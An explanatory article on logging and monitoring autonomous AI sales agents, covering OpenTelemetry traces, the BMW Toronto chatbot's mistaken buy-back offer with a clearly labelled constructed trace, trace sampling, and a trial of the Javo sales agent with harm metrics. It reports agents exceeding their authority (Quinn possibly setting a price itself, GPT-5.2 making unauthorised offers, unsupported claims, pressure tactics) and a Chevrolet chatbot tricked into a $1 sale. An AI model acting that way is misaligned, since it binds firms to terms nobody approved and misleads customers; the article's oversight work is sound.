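# Observability for autonomous sales agents: what to log, how it helps firms change agents safely, and where monitoring fails

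## Sales agents and the records they leave

A sales agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps towards a sale without a person approving each one. It may write to potential customers, answer enquiries, quote prices, book meetings, update customer records and take orders. It is built around a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. Ordinary software gives the model the customer's message and the firm's instructions, and connects it to other systems such as a price list, an email service or a customer database. When the model's output contains a request to one of those systems, known as a tool call, the software carries out the request.

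Older sales chatbots followed scripts, which a manager could read to learn every price the bot might quote. A sales agent built on a language model writes a new reply each time, so its manager learns what it offers mostly from records of its past offers. The quality of those records affects how well the firm can explain a disputed offer and how many customers a fault reaches before anyone notices.

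The main official surveys do not count sales agents separately, so their figures mostly give upper bounds. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI in some business function from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey and reports that 52% of the businesses using AI had it in sales and marketing. That is roughly 9% of all businesses, but it includes those where a salesperson uses a chatbot to edit emails as well as those where an agent closes sales. Only about a tenth of the businesses contacted responded. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Canadian businesses use AI and that 28.2% of those use virtual agents or chatbots,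 though not necessarily for sales.

Only one of these surveys, *AI Adoption Research* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), asked about agents by name. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 firms with at least five staff between February and May 2025. Some 16% used AI, and 7% of those used "agentic AI", so about one firm in a hundred used agents of any kind. Newer figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) show that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used some AI in June 2026, but the ONS categories do not include agents. The share using agents has probably risen since the DSIT survey, but none of these surveys measures by how much.

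### One enquiry, from first message to order

Suppose a firm sells office furniture online. On a Monday a customer writes to ask whether it can supply 40 chairs by the 14th and whether it offers a discount. The list price is £120 a chair, and the firm gives 10% off orders of 50 chairs or more.

The software passes the message to the model, which outputs a tool call to search the customer database for the customer's email address. The database returns an account with one earlier order. The software adds this result to the text and runs the model again, which produces a second tool call, to the price list. On the third run the model writes an offer of 40 chairs at £108 each, with delivery by the 14th, and the software passes it to the email service. The customer has not replied by Wednesday, so a timer restarts the agent, which sends a reminder repeating the offer. On Thursday the customer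 accepts, and the agent enters an order for £4,320.

All the data that the system sends out about this activity is telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide from an open-source project that maintains a common standard for such data, defines its main forms. A log is a message with a timestamp, for example a line recording that the agent queried the price list at 10:02:14. Taken alone, it need not belong to any particular customer. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as enquiries per hour or the share of tool calls that fail. A span records one unit of work, with its start, its end and some details; the price lookup is one span. A trace joins the spans of a single request, so that a reader can see that the price lookup followed the customer lookup and came before the offer. For the furniture enquiry the spans would look like this:

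| Span | Technical result | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Completed | Customer's message in, request for the account out |
| Tool call: customer database | Success | One account, one earlier order |
| Model call | Completed | Request for the chair's price |
| Tool call: price list | Success | £120; 10% off from 50 chairs |
| Model call | Completed | Offer: 40 chairs at £108, by the 14th |
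| Tool call: email service | Success | Offer sent |
| Model call, Wednesday | Completed | Reminder with the same terms |
| Tool call: email service | Success | Reminder sent |
| Model call, Thursday | Completed | Acceptance in, request to enter the order out |
| Tool call: order system | Success | 40 chairs at £108 |

Conventional tracing concentrates on the first two columns. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to run and repair agent systems, explain why agents need the third. In ordinary web services, fixed formats largely determine what one component sends to another, so the path of a request reveals most of what happened. An agent's inputs and outputs are generated text that can differ from run to run, and a trace without them leaves out the offer itself. (A complete log also needs fields that the table omits, such as the version of the instructions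 in force.)

A standard trace follows one request, which usually finishes in seconds, but this sale ran from Monday to Thursday, and the reminder and the order each began as a new request. Unless the software attaches one identifier to the whole conversation, the firm ends up with three traces and has to match them by hand. A useful trace for a sales agent therefore links every step in the conversation, however many days it lasts.

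### How a run without errors can contain a false promise

Every technical result in the table is a success, but the offer had two mistakes. An order of forty chairs does not qualify for the discount, so the price should have been £4,800. The agent also promised a delivery date without looking one up.

A success code means that the receiving system got a correctly formatted request and carried it out. The email service checks that the address is valid but has no information about chair prices. The order system will accept either £108 or £120 unless the firm has added a guardrail (a rule outside the model that blocks or holds an action) to compare the order with the price list. The price list returned the correct rule. The model made the error when it turned that rule into an offer, and no component checked that step.

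Wang and colleagues write that "task completion does not necessarily imply task success" and give two invented examples. In one, a patient asks an agent to move a medical appointment but to keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no new one. Each tool call succeeds, and the only fault is their order. In the other, an expense agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, again with every span complete.

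Unlike the furniture offer, the technical fault in their sample refund log produces a warning and an error. One component labels a field "reason" where the next expects "refund_reason_code". The log records a warning about the mismatch and then an error when the refund system rejects the request, all within 0.7 seconds. Any alarm on failed calls would detect the error, and the rejection itself stops the refund.

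Ordinary software has a version of this problem. OpenTelemetry's example is a web shop that is never down but does not always put the black shoes in the basket when the customer clicks on them. A programmer can often track down such a bug by repeating the click. Repetition is weaker evidence with agents because, as Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025) stress in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, a paper from IBM Research, an agent can take different routes to different results from identical inputs. If the manager sends the same enquiry again on Friday and gets the right price, she learns very little about what happened on Monday, so she needs the record that the system made at the time.

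### Kinds of sales agent and the cost of their mistakes

An outbound agent contacts people who have not asked to hear from it. One bad message does little harm, perhaps irritating a prospect, but the agent can repeat the same error to thousands of people before the first of them answers. The firm cannot recall an email once it has arrived, so it can only send a correction, which is also unwanted.

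An inbound chat agent answers people who contact the firm with a question. A mistake usually reaches one person at a time, but that person may be about to spend money based on the answer. If the firm corrects a wrong price within minutes, it loses some goodwill, but once the customer has ordered, the firm has to honour the price or argue about it.

Some agents can also change prices or records, and their mistakes affect everything that uses the changed data. A wrong price in a web shop applies to every visitor. Staff can restore the old price in seconds, but the orders placed in the meantime remain. If the agent overwrites a customer's details, the old ones are lost unless the database keeps earlier values.

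One product can do all of this, as the furniture agent did when it answered an enquiry, sent an unprompted reminder and wrote to the order system. It therefore makes more sense to set limits for each action than for the agent as a whole. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes the usual arrangements: a person approves an action beforehand, a person reviews it afterwards, or the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask. The furniture firm could let reminders go out unchecked and hold any discount for approval. Approval takes time, though, and an agent that needs it for every message no longer fits the definition of a sales agent given above.

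### Observability and monitoring

Monitoring means tracking chosen measures in telemetry and raising an alarm when one crosses a limit. Observability is how well people can work out from telemetry what a system did and why.

Monitoring depends on somebody having thought of the fault in advance. The furniture firm might monitor failed tool calls, reply times and the share of enquiries that end in an order. While the agent was giving 10% off to customers who didn't qualify, failed calls and reply times would have looked normal. The share of enquiries ending in an order might even have gone up, since customers are more likely to buy with a discount.

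OpenTelemetry describes observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside, including questions about "unknown unknowns". Its practical test is whether engineers can investigate a problem using data they already have, without first adding new instruments. Suppose that after a complaint, the manager wants to know how often the agent gave the bulk discount on fewer than 50 chairs last month. She can count the cases if the stored traces hold the text of each offer alongside the result from the price list. If the firm kept only metrics and success codes, she has to start recording now and wait for the agent to repeat the mistake.

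Moshkovich and Zeltyn treat observing behaviour, calculating metrics and detecting issues as separate stages. A firm can have a full dashboard and still have no copy of what its agent promised. For the observing stage, Zhou and colleagues propose logging every model call, tool call, memory read or write, and branching decision, with links from each action to what led to it. A busy agent would produce a lot of data this way. Moshkovich and Zeltyn suggest keeping a statistical sample and recording more when something looks abnormal. This is sensible for finding common faults but works badly for disputes, because a customer disputing an offer asks about one particular conversation, and a 5% sample will usually not contain it.

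Wang and colleagues compare 17 observability tools and judge that the field still builds largely for monitoring. They also judge that the data are often too incomplete or too poor in meaning even to detect faults specific to agents. The "why" in the definition is even harder to establish. A trace can include the reasons a model wrote down before acting, which help an investigator tell a misreading from a broken tool. But the model also generated those reasons, and they may be wrong in the same way as the offer.

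### Three questions for every case

An action can be reconstructed if a person who was not there can establish from the records what the agent sent or changed, for whom, on what data and under which instructions. Often the records allow only part of this. For example, a firm may find an offer in its sent mail but have no copy of what the price list returned that day. It can then prove that it made the offer, but it cannot tell whether the model misapplied a correct rule or followed an outdated one. The first fault calls for a change to the agent or a guardrail, and the second for a new price list.

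The time a firm takes to find a fault should be counted from the first wrong action, which may be weeks before the first complaint. In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 32 tasks, some of them in order processing. They planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs, for instance by making the agent pick the wrong order. Every update left a permanent entry, so the agent could later correct an order but could not undo having touched the wrong one. With no intervention, 25% of runs ended in the correct state. When the agent could make repairs after failing a final check, 99% did, but the share of runs free of unsafe actions stayed at 50%. Interrupting the agent during the run, when a detector found a fault, raised that share to 87.5%. In the remaining runs, the harmful step had become irreversible before the next check. The detector caught all 72 planted faults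 and raised no false alarms. Detectors are unlikely to do as well on real sales conversations, so the experiment is better evidence that interruption helps than of how much it helps.

An agent's telemetry covers only what passes through the agent. In the telemetry, a customer who distrusts an odd offer and buys elsewhere looks the same as one who loses interest. If a colleague in accounts quietly honours a wrong price, the order looks like any other. People or language models reading the traces will also overlook some of the faults recorded there. To find what was missed, a firm has to compare the traces with evidence the agent did not produce, such as complaints, returns, invoices and the logs of other systems the agent used.

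## BMW Toronto's mistaken offer and the log needed to explain it

In June 2026 CBC News, Canada's public broadcaster, reported that a BMW dealership in Toronto had gone back on an offer for a used car because its AI agent had made it by mistake. The customer still had the text messages, so nobody disputed the sum. It is much less clear how the agent arrived at that sum, because the dealership has published no logs and its brief explanation fits more than one fault.

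### The offer and its withdrawal

Zack Giacomelli bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from BMW Toronto in 2023. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*, one of several motoring-site retellings of CBC's report, the car had developed serious problems and was back at the dealership for repair when he asked whether the dealer would buy it back. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him, confirming how much he still owed on his car loan and opening talks about a sale. Quinn then offered $27,162.79, exactly the loan balance. (All sums are in Canadian dollars.) Quinn promised "no money owing, and no cash back", according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*.

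Giacomelli countered with $28,500, according to Jalopnik, or $28,000, according to The Autopian. Quinn answered that the amount sounded reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, then proposed to "lock in today at 3:30". Moments later, by Giacomelli's account, a sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer and told him that Quinn was a chatbot. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* reports that the dealership was willing to pay at most $20,000, so Quinn's offer of $27,162.79 was about 36% above the staff's limit. Giacomelli said he had no idea that he was texting with software, and Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) reports that Quinn never identified itself as AI. The dealership reinstated Quinn's offer after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted.

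The dealership noticed the mistake quickly, before any money changed hands. It is unclear from these reports what alerted the sales consultant, or whether Quinn had already made the same mistake with other customers. If the dealership stores its offers alongside its customers' loan balances, it can check for other cases in a few minutes by listing every offer that matches the customer's loan balance to the cent.

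### Who answers for a chatbot's offer

Blaming the chatbot was unlikely to help the dealership in court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal made the airline pay a refund that its website chatbot had offered a customer against company policy. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal, as quoted by The Autopian, called this argument remarkable and replied that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

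That tribunal hears small claims in one province, and its decisions do not bind courts in Ontario. Its ruling also concerned wrong information about a general rule, whereas a court in the BMW case would have had to decide whether two parties had agreed on a price. In ordinary contract law, a counteroffer normally cancels the offer it answers, so Giacomelli may have lost his claim to $27,162.79 when he asked for more. However, according to The Drive, a lawyer consulted by CBC said that Giacomelli could reasonably think there was an agreement, even though he had not accepted the offer, because Quinn had set up a meeting to lock it in.

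The agreed price depends on the exact words and order of the messages, and press accounts differ even on the size of the counteroffer. No court had to decide, because the dealership gave in. Another firm in this position would want its own exact, timestamped copy of every message it delivered, instead of relying on the customer's screenshots.

The Air Canada error was also easier to diagnose, because anyone at the airline could compare the chatbot's answer with the written refund policy. There is no written policy on the price of one particular X3 that needs major repairs. The right price came from the judgement of the dealership's staff, and finding out how the offer went wrong requires tracing the number in the text message back to its source.

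### Where the $27,162.79 could have come from

Sales manager Scott Shadbolt told CBC that a human employee's miscommunication led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the amount the dealership would pay. Jalopnik reports that he also said the dealership had never programmed Quinn to negotiate by itself, only to pass on offers from staff.

This leaves open what the employee did. The employee may have typed the loan balance into the box for the approved offer, in which case Quinn correctly passed on a wrong number. Or the employee may have written a loose note, such as "27,162.79 to clear the loan", which the model misread as an offer. Shadbolt's statement fits the second possibility slightly better, because he describes a misunderstanding by the software as well as one among people. But his is the only account from anyone with access to the records, and it comes from a business explaining an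 embarrassing mistake to a reporter.

According to the trade newsletter Automotive AI Summit, however, Quinn took the loan balance from the conversation and treated it as the buyback price, with no employee involved. The newsletter offers no evidence for this, but the loan balance had come up in the texts before the offer. If this account is right, Quinn set a price without authority. Quinn also called the customer's counteroffer reasonable, which is weak evidence for this account because software that only passes on staff offers has no basis for that judgment. But Quinn did refer the figure to "the team", and a model can easily produce a friendly phrase without having set the original price.

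The ordinary software connecting Quinn to the dealership's database might also have fetched the wrong field. Staff might have entered $20,000 correctly, and Quinn might have received the loan balance labelled "offer". This doesn't fit well with Shadbolt's mention of a human miscommunication, but an investigator should still rule it out.

An investigator with the logs could tell these apart by reading what happened just before the offer:

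| Explanation | Records just before the offer | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Employee entered the wrong amount | $27,162.79 in the approved-offer field, with the employee's name | Check amounts when staff enter them |
| Model misread a staff note | Loan balance in a free-text note; approved-offer field empty | Give the model a labelled amount, not a note |
| Software fetched the wrong field | $20,000 in the database, $27,162.79 in the tool result | Correct the connection to the database |
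| Agent set the price itself | No figure from staff at all | Block any offer that lacks an approved amount |

OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the case as a malfunction of the AI system. That may be wrong, because if an employee entered the loan balance in the offer box, the AI system did what the dealership had set it up to do.

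Customers can also cause such offers. Jalopnik recalls a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1 after a user tricked it. None of the reports suggests that Giacomelli did anything similar, and his messages are enough to check whether he did.

### A constructed trace of the conversation

The following trace is constructed because the dealership's logs are not public. The offer, counteroffer, appointment and phone call come from the press reports. The times, identifiers, tools, staff note and guardrail are invented. The trace assumes that the model misread a staff note. Every row would also carry a customer number (K-2093), a conversation number (C-4471) and a configuration version (Q-58), which identifies the exact model, prompt, rules, tools and source data in use.

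| Time | Step | Contents of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Enquiry arrives | Customer wants to sell back a 2021 X3 |
| 10:02 | Tool call: customer database | In: phone number. Out: bought 2023, loan balance $27,162.79 |
| 10:03 | Model call, then text service | Message confirming the loan balance and asking about the car; delivered |
| 10:20 | Tool call: valuation desk | In: model, mileage, repairs due. Out: note from employee E-17, "27,162.79 to clear the loan"; approved-offer field empty |
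| 10:21 | Model call | In: instructions, conversation, note. Out: offer of $27,162.79. Source of amount: note from E-17 |
| 10:21 | Authority check | Quinn may pass on approved offers only; approval number missing |
| 10:21 | Guardrail | Rule G-4, no offer above $40,000: allowed |
| 10:21 | Human approval | None requested |
| 10:21 | Text service | Exact wording of the offer; delivered |
| 10:34 | Model call, then text service | In: higher counteroffer. Out: sounds reasonable, team will consider it; delivered |
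| 10:35 | Tool call: calendar | Appointment at 15:30; confirmation delivered |
| 10:41 | Entry by staff | Sales consultant phoned and withdrew the offer: wrong amount |
| Later | Entry by staff | Manager reinstated the offer; dealership bought the car for $27,162.79 |

As with the furniture order, every technical step succeeds. The fault lies between the note at 10:20 and the offer at 10:21, and a reader needs the contents of both to see it.

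The source of the amount is the hardest entry to obtain. By 10:21 the model has received the figure 27,162.79 three times: in the database result, in its own earlier message and in the staff note. All three are identical, so a search of the trace cannot show which of them the model used, and the model's own account may be wrong. The dealership can avoid the problem by not letting the model write the amount at all. The model would instead output a request to send offer number V-311, and ordinary software would look up the approved amount under that number and insert it in the message. The source is then certain, and without an approved offer there is no number to request. (Staff could still approve a wrong amount, and the software would need to stop the model from typing a price into some other message.)

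Authority, guardrail and approval entries look alike but record different things. The authority entry records what the dealership allowed Quinn to offer and who decided that. The guardrail entry records which rule the software applied and the result. In the constructed trace, nothing enforces the limit on Quinn's authority. The authority check finds that the approval number is missing but cannot stop the message, and the only rule that can stop it has a ceiling far too high for this car. If that rule had held any offer more than 10% above a valuation of $20,000, it would have caught this one, even if an employee had typed the wrong amount.

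The approval entry should record what the approver saw, along with their name and the time. An employee who sees only the figure 27,162.79 before clicking "approve" has checked very little. The same employee would probably have stopped the offer if the screen had also shown the valuation and the loan balance.

Todd Phillips, who edits a trade magazine for Canadian dealers, sees the lack of human approval as the immediate problem. In Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), he argues that a system's authority should match the risk. A chatbot can answer routine questions or book appointments with little oversight, he says, but should not make a binding purchase offer without human approval. Phillips wants dealers to keep adopting AI, and he based his diagnosis on news reports, not the dealership's records. His rule is still reasonable and holds under most of the explanations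 in the table.

BMW Toronto has gone further and will let only human employees present buyback offers, Carscoops reports. It will also tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Having employees present offers stops the model from misreading notes or setting prices itself, even without a full diagnosis of what went wrong. An employee could still confuse a loan balance with an offer, which is how the dealership says the trouble began, but someone who knows used cars would probably question the figure before reading it to a customer. The change also means that staff now do work the dealership had handed to software. With a log that showed exactly where the number went wrong, the dealership could have considered a narrower fix.

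People have to enter the last two rows of the trace by hand, because the phone call and the manager's decision took place outside the agent's software. Without those rows, the trace ends with a booked appointment, and a dashboard would count the conversation as a success.

### What the existing standards record

A firm doesn't have to invent all these fields. OpenTelemetry also publishes "semantic conventions", agreed names for the fields in telemetry. If two products store the conversation number as `gen_ai.conversation.id`, a firm can search their records together. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the names for generative AI. They cover much of what happened inside Quinn: the model's input and output messages, the instructions, the tool calls with their inputs and results, and the agent's version.

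These names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a vendor of telemetry software, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, and in May 2026 the conventions still had the status "Development". Wang (2026), writing for another vendor, TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June so they could develop at their own pace, and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice at the old address, confirms the move. Both vendors benefit if the standard succeeds, so their caution about its status is fairly credible.

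Release 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. A firm that searches a year of stored conversations for one name will miss the traces stored under the other. Two programs in the same firm may also use different names at the same time. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in a version from before the move, tells developers whose software follows release 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default and offer the new ones as an option. It is therefore worth storing the conventions' release number with each trace.

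A more serious risk for a sales firm is that a trace can follow the conventions and still leave out the offer. The only fields OpenTelemetry always requires for a run of an agent are the type of operation and the model's provider. The software should add the conversation number and the agent's version when it has them. The text of the messages and the agent's instructions are "opt-in", so the software records them only if the firm switches this on. This default is reasonable because the messages are likely to contain customers' personal data. But with the default settings, BMW Toronto would know only that a certain provider's model completed a response at 10:21 and how long the response was. The log would not include the price, so the firm would have to get it from the customer's phone.

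Even with text recording on, some contents can be missing. The conventions specify at least an identifier for each document the agent retrieves and a score for how well it matched the search. If staff edit the document the next day, the identifier leads to the new text, and the investigator cannot see what the model received. The firm has to keep the old version or copy the text into the trace. OpenTelemetry also allows software to shorten long messages, which saves space but may remove the sentence with the price.

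AgentTrace, a research tool from the University of California, Berkeley, records more of the agent's surroundings (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026). The Python package wraps each of the agent's functions, so the agent's own code needs no changes. The wrapper records an event when a function starts and another when it ends, or an error event if it fails. The package sorts these records into three "surfaces". The operational surface holds the functions called, their status and their duration. The cognitive surface holds prompts, responses and any reasoning the model wrote out. The contextual surface holds contact with outside systems such as databases and web services. All three share fields such as a timestamp, a trace identifier and a span identifier, so an investigator can match a database lookup with the reasoning that followed it.

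For Quinn, the most useful part would be the "provenance" field on the contextual surface, which notes where retrieved data came from. However, the field describes a whole lookup and does not link a specific number in a text message to a specific database entry. The tool also stores summaries of function inputs and results, which is a weakness in sales disputes. Depending on how a firm sets this up, the record of the valuation might give the note's type and length but omit the words "to clear the loan", which are essential to explaining the mistaken offer. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low, but they report no measurements of it and no test of whether the tool helps investigators find faults faster.

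The table compares the fields in the constructed trace with both schemes.

| Field | OpenTelemetry | AgentTrace | What the firm must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | None in the generative AI list | None | Its own customer number |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Trace identifier | The same number on texts, calls and appointments |
| Configuration version | Agent version, model, instructions, tool definitions | Agent name, model | Versions of guardrails, price data and message templates |
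| Text retrieved | Document identifier and score | Source and summary | The text itself, or a stored version of it |
| Tool inputs and results | Both, in full if recorded | Summaries | Full values for anything that affects a price |
| Source of each number | None | Provenance of each lookup | A link from the number in the message to the entry it came from |
| Authority for the offer | None | None | The limit, who set it and when |
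| Guardrail decision | None; evaluation fields come closest | None | The rule, its version, the amounts compared and the result |
| Human approval | None | None | Name, time, amount and what the approver saw |
| Message delivered | Model's output | Model's output | The text that left the firm, with the delivery receipt |
| Later outcome | None | None | Order, withdrawal, complaint, refund or payment |

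The evaluation fields are meant for scores, such as a "pass" or "fail" on whether a response was relevant. A firm could also store a guardrail's result there, but "fail" does not show whether the software then blocked the message or sent it anyway, so the firm should record that action separately.

The delivered message can also differ from the model's output, because ordinary software may add a signature, fill in a template, split a long text or fail to send it. In a dispute, the customer will produce the message that arrived on their phone, so the firm needs a copy of that message too.

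The table has gaps because both schemes describe how a program works and leave out facts about the business, such as whether an employee had approved a price for a used car. Software vendors cannot supply this information because they do not know who at a dealership may approve what. Firms can add their own fields to any OpenTelemetry span, so the technical work is small. It is harder to decide who has authority over prices and to get staff to record approvals in a form that software can check instead of in a free-text note.

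### What full traces cost to store

Text takes little space, but a simple trace stores the same text many times, because the language model receives its instructions and the whole conversation again at every call. Suppose a conversation has 12 model calls, the instructions and tool definitions take up 20 kilobytes, and each exchange adds one kilobyte. The trace then stores 240 kilobytes of instructions and tool definitions and 78 kilobytes of conversation, or 318 in total. At 100,000 conversations a month, that makes about 32 gigabytes. If the firm stores each message once and the instructions once per configuration version, the same conversations take up only about 1.2 gigabytes.

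The compact form, which stores each message once, can make logs harder to search. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry moved away from recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced many small events that were hard to search and match up. A firm that stores messages this way therefore needs reliable conversation IDs and a way to reassemble what the model received at each call.

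A single dealership could keep everything in either form. A firm with hundreds of thousands of conversations would still need only modest disk space, but many commercial tracing products charge by the volume of data they take in. Storing full text also exposes more personal data in a breach, and privacy law limits how long a firm may keep that data. For these reasons, firms keep only a sample of their traces.

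### Why common sampling rules would lose this conversation

Some software decides whether to keep a trace as soon as it begins. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that should be available at the start of a span because they can matter for this decision: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. These fields are the same for a good offer and a bad one, so the software is about as likely to keep a trace with a sales mistake as one without.

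Other software waits until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it. A common rule is to keep every trace that contains an error and a small share of the rest. This suits web services, where most faults raise errors, but the conversation with Quinn probably raised none. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a span gets an error type only if the operation ended in an error, so the rule would treat the whole conversation as a success. If the dealership kept 5% of successful traces, it would have a 95% chance of losing this one.

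The chance of keeping a whole conversation falls further when the software splits it into several traces, such as the three from the furniture sale. If the software decides on each trace separately and keeps 5%, the chance of keeping all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. The firm can raise this back to one in 20 by basing the decision on the conversation number, so that all traces from a conversation are kept or discarded together.

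The rule can keep more than one in 20 of the conversations that may lead to disputes only if it takes account of what happened in them. A firm could keep every conversation in which the agent named a sum of money, gave a discount, booked an appointment or took an order, or in which a guardrail held a message, an employee stepped in or the customer complained. It should also keep a random sample of the rest, because records made up mostly of offers and disputes would distort estimates of how often the agent goes wrong.

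Such a rule can also miss cases. A search for sums of money would find "$27,162.79" but not "we'll take the car and clear your loan", which promises the same thing without a figure. Complaints often arrive after the software has decided what to delete, so it is safer to keep all conversations in full for as long as disputes usually take to surface, say 90 days, and only then begin sampling.

After that period, the firm can keep a short record of every offer and only a sample of the full traces. The offer record needs the fields that decided the Quinn case: customer, conversation, configuration version, amount, source of the amount, authority, guardrail result, approval, exact message and outcome. At roughly two kilobytes each, 100,000 records take up 200 megabytes. The software should write this record before it sends the message, and hold the message if the write fails. AlSayyad and colleagues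 instead designed AgentTrace so that a logging failure never stops the agent, which keeps a service running but also allows an offer to go out with no record of where the price came from.

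## A trial on 100 websites, with audits and stopping rules

A firm that keeps full records of its sales agent still has to decide who reads them, how often, and which findings are bad enough to switch the agent off. The preprint *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes one approach, used in a trial of Javo, a sales agent that answered questions on 100 live websites from 1 May to 30 September 2026. It reports measures of harm alongside the sales results. Tannenbaum, the only author, runs the company behind Javo. Outsiders can at least check the published numbers against each other, and some are inconsistent.

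### The four groups

The trial assigned 14.8 million visitors at random to four groups:

| Group | Visitors | Visitors who chatted |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 2.6 million | None |
| Javo | 5.6 million | 452,000 (8.07%) |
| Agent running on GPT-5.2 | 5.7 million | 459,500 (8.06%) |
| Human staff | 0.9 million | 52,200 (5.80%) |

Javo is a language model with extra training on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Its rival, GPT-5.2, is a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Tannenbaum chose GPT-5.2 in April 2026 because it had the best score among frontier models (the leading general-purpose models) on SalesLLM, a test in which models sell to simulated customers.

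Both agents used the same chat window, greeting, product data and guardrails, and both introduced themselves as AI. Their shared instructions listed the offers each site allowed and prohibited any others. A sales trainer also wrote general sales advice for GPT-5.2 and had 14 hours to do it, the same amount of time the company had spent tuning Javo's instructions. On the 20 sites where staff already answered live chat, the trial compared Javo with 59 human associates, counting only visitors who first arrived during staffed hours.

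Visitors who open a chat are often closer to buying than those who don't, so comparing the two would make any agent look more effective than it is. The comparison with no agent avoids this by counting everyone in each group, whether or not they chatted. Comparing the two AI agents among chatters alone is also fair, because visitors write their first message before either model responds. The share of visitors who opened a chat was nearly equal for the two AI agents, which supports this. Fewer visitors opened a chat with a human, so those who did may have been a different mix of people.

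### What Javo sold

On the 85 sites that take orders or bookings, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Across all 100 sites, it raised conversion by 8.0% (4.1% to 11.9%). Conversion is the share of visitors who buy, book or leave their details as a serious prospect. The effect varied between sites, and the analysis predicts a gain in revenue per visitor of between 2.3% and 17.7% for a new site.

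Chatters were 21.6% more likely to convert with Javo than with GPT-5.2 (16.9% to 26.3%), and revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher (11.2% to 22.6%). Javo and the human staff had about equal conversion rates, 11.26% for Javo's chatters and 11.20% for the staff's, a relative difference of 0.5% (-5.0% to +6.0%). A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo, $0.14 with GPT-5.2 and $3.40 with a person.

These results imply that GPT-5.2 earned about 6% less than having no agent, because Javo earned 10.0% more than no agent and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2 (1.100 ÷ 1.169 = 0.94). Tannenbaum does not discuss this implied loss, and the intervals are wide enough that GPT-5.2's true effect may have been nil.

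The 16.9% difference is also hard to explain by itself. About 92% of visitors in both groups never chatted and saw the same website, so the whole difference must come from the other 8%. If those chatters bought 21.6% more often and spent the same per order, they would have to bring in 78% of all revenue to account for it. The trial's planning assumptions put their share of purchases closer to 30%. Larger orders could explain the gap, but the results tables do not include order values. Tannenbaum had expected a difference of 1% to 4% on this measure.

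An earlier experiment gives a sense of what effects are plausible. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied a pre-sale chatbot at a large cross-border online retailer in September and October 2023. The main comparison covered 44,614 consumers who asked for help before buying. Some reached the chatbot, and the rest got the retailer's usual automatic message that no service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3% and conversion by 21.7%. The standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 28% for the sales effect. Compared with human agents, the chatbot's sales were 3.7% higher, with an interval from about -6% to +14%.

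Both experiments therefore find that a chatbot beats no service and comes close to human staff. But Fang and colleagues measured the gain among people who asked for help, while Javo's 10.0% is a gain across all visitors, most of whom didn't ask for help. If visitors who chat would otherwise account for 30% of revenue, Javo must have raised their spending by about a third, twice the effect at the retailer. A newer model and different products could explain the larger effect, but the 10.0% should be treated as in the upper part of a plausible range.

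### Measures of harm

A guardrail metric is a measure of harm, such as returns or complaints, that must stay within a limit while a firm improves sales. A guardrail can block a single bad offer, whereas a guardrail metric shows whether harm has risen over many conversations. Under the trial's rules, a sales gain counted as a success only if all of these metrics stayed within their limits:

| Guardrail metric | Javo | Comparison | Limit |
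|---|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | No agent: 4.1% | 0.5 points above no agent |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | No agent: 12.2% | 0.5 points above no agent |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | No agent: 0.20 | 0.05 above no agent |
| Unsupported claims, share of audited agent messages | 0.15% | GPT-5.2: 0.56% | 1.0% |
| Pressure tactics, share of audited agent messages | 0.01% | GPT-5.2: 0.05% | 0.1% |
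| Unauthorised offers | 0 | GPT-5.2: 3 | None |

For returns, cancellations and complaints, the upper end of the confidence interval has to stay below the limit. This is stricter than requiring no significant increase, because a trial with too few orders fails instead of passing by default. Tannenbaum states this rule but gives no intervals for the guardrail metrics, though readers can calculate one for complaints. The rates imply about 1,000 complaints in the Javo group and 520 in the group with no agent, so the difference is -0.02 per 1,000 visitors, give or take 0.02, which is well within the limit.

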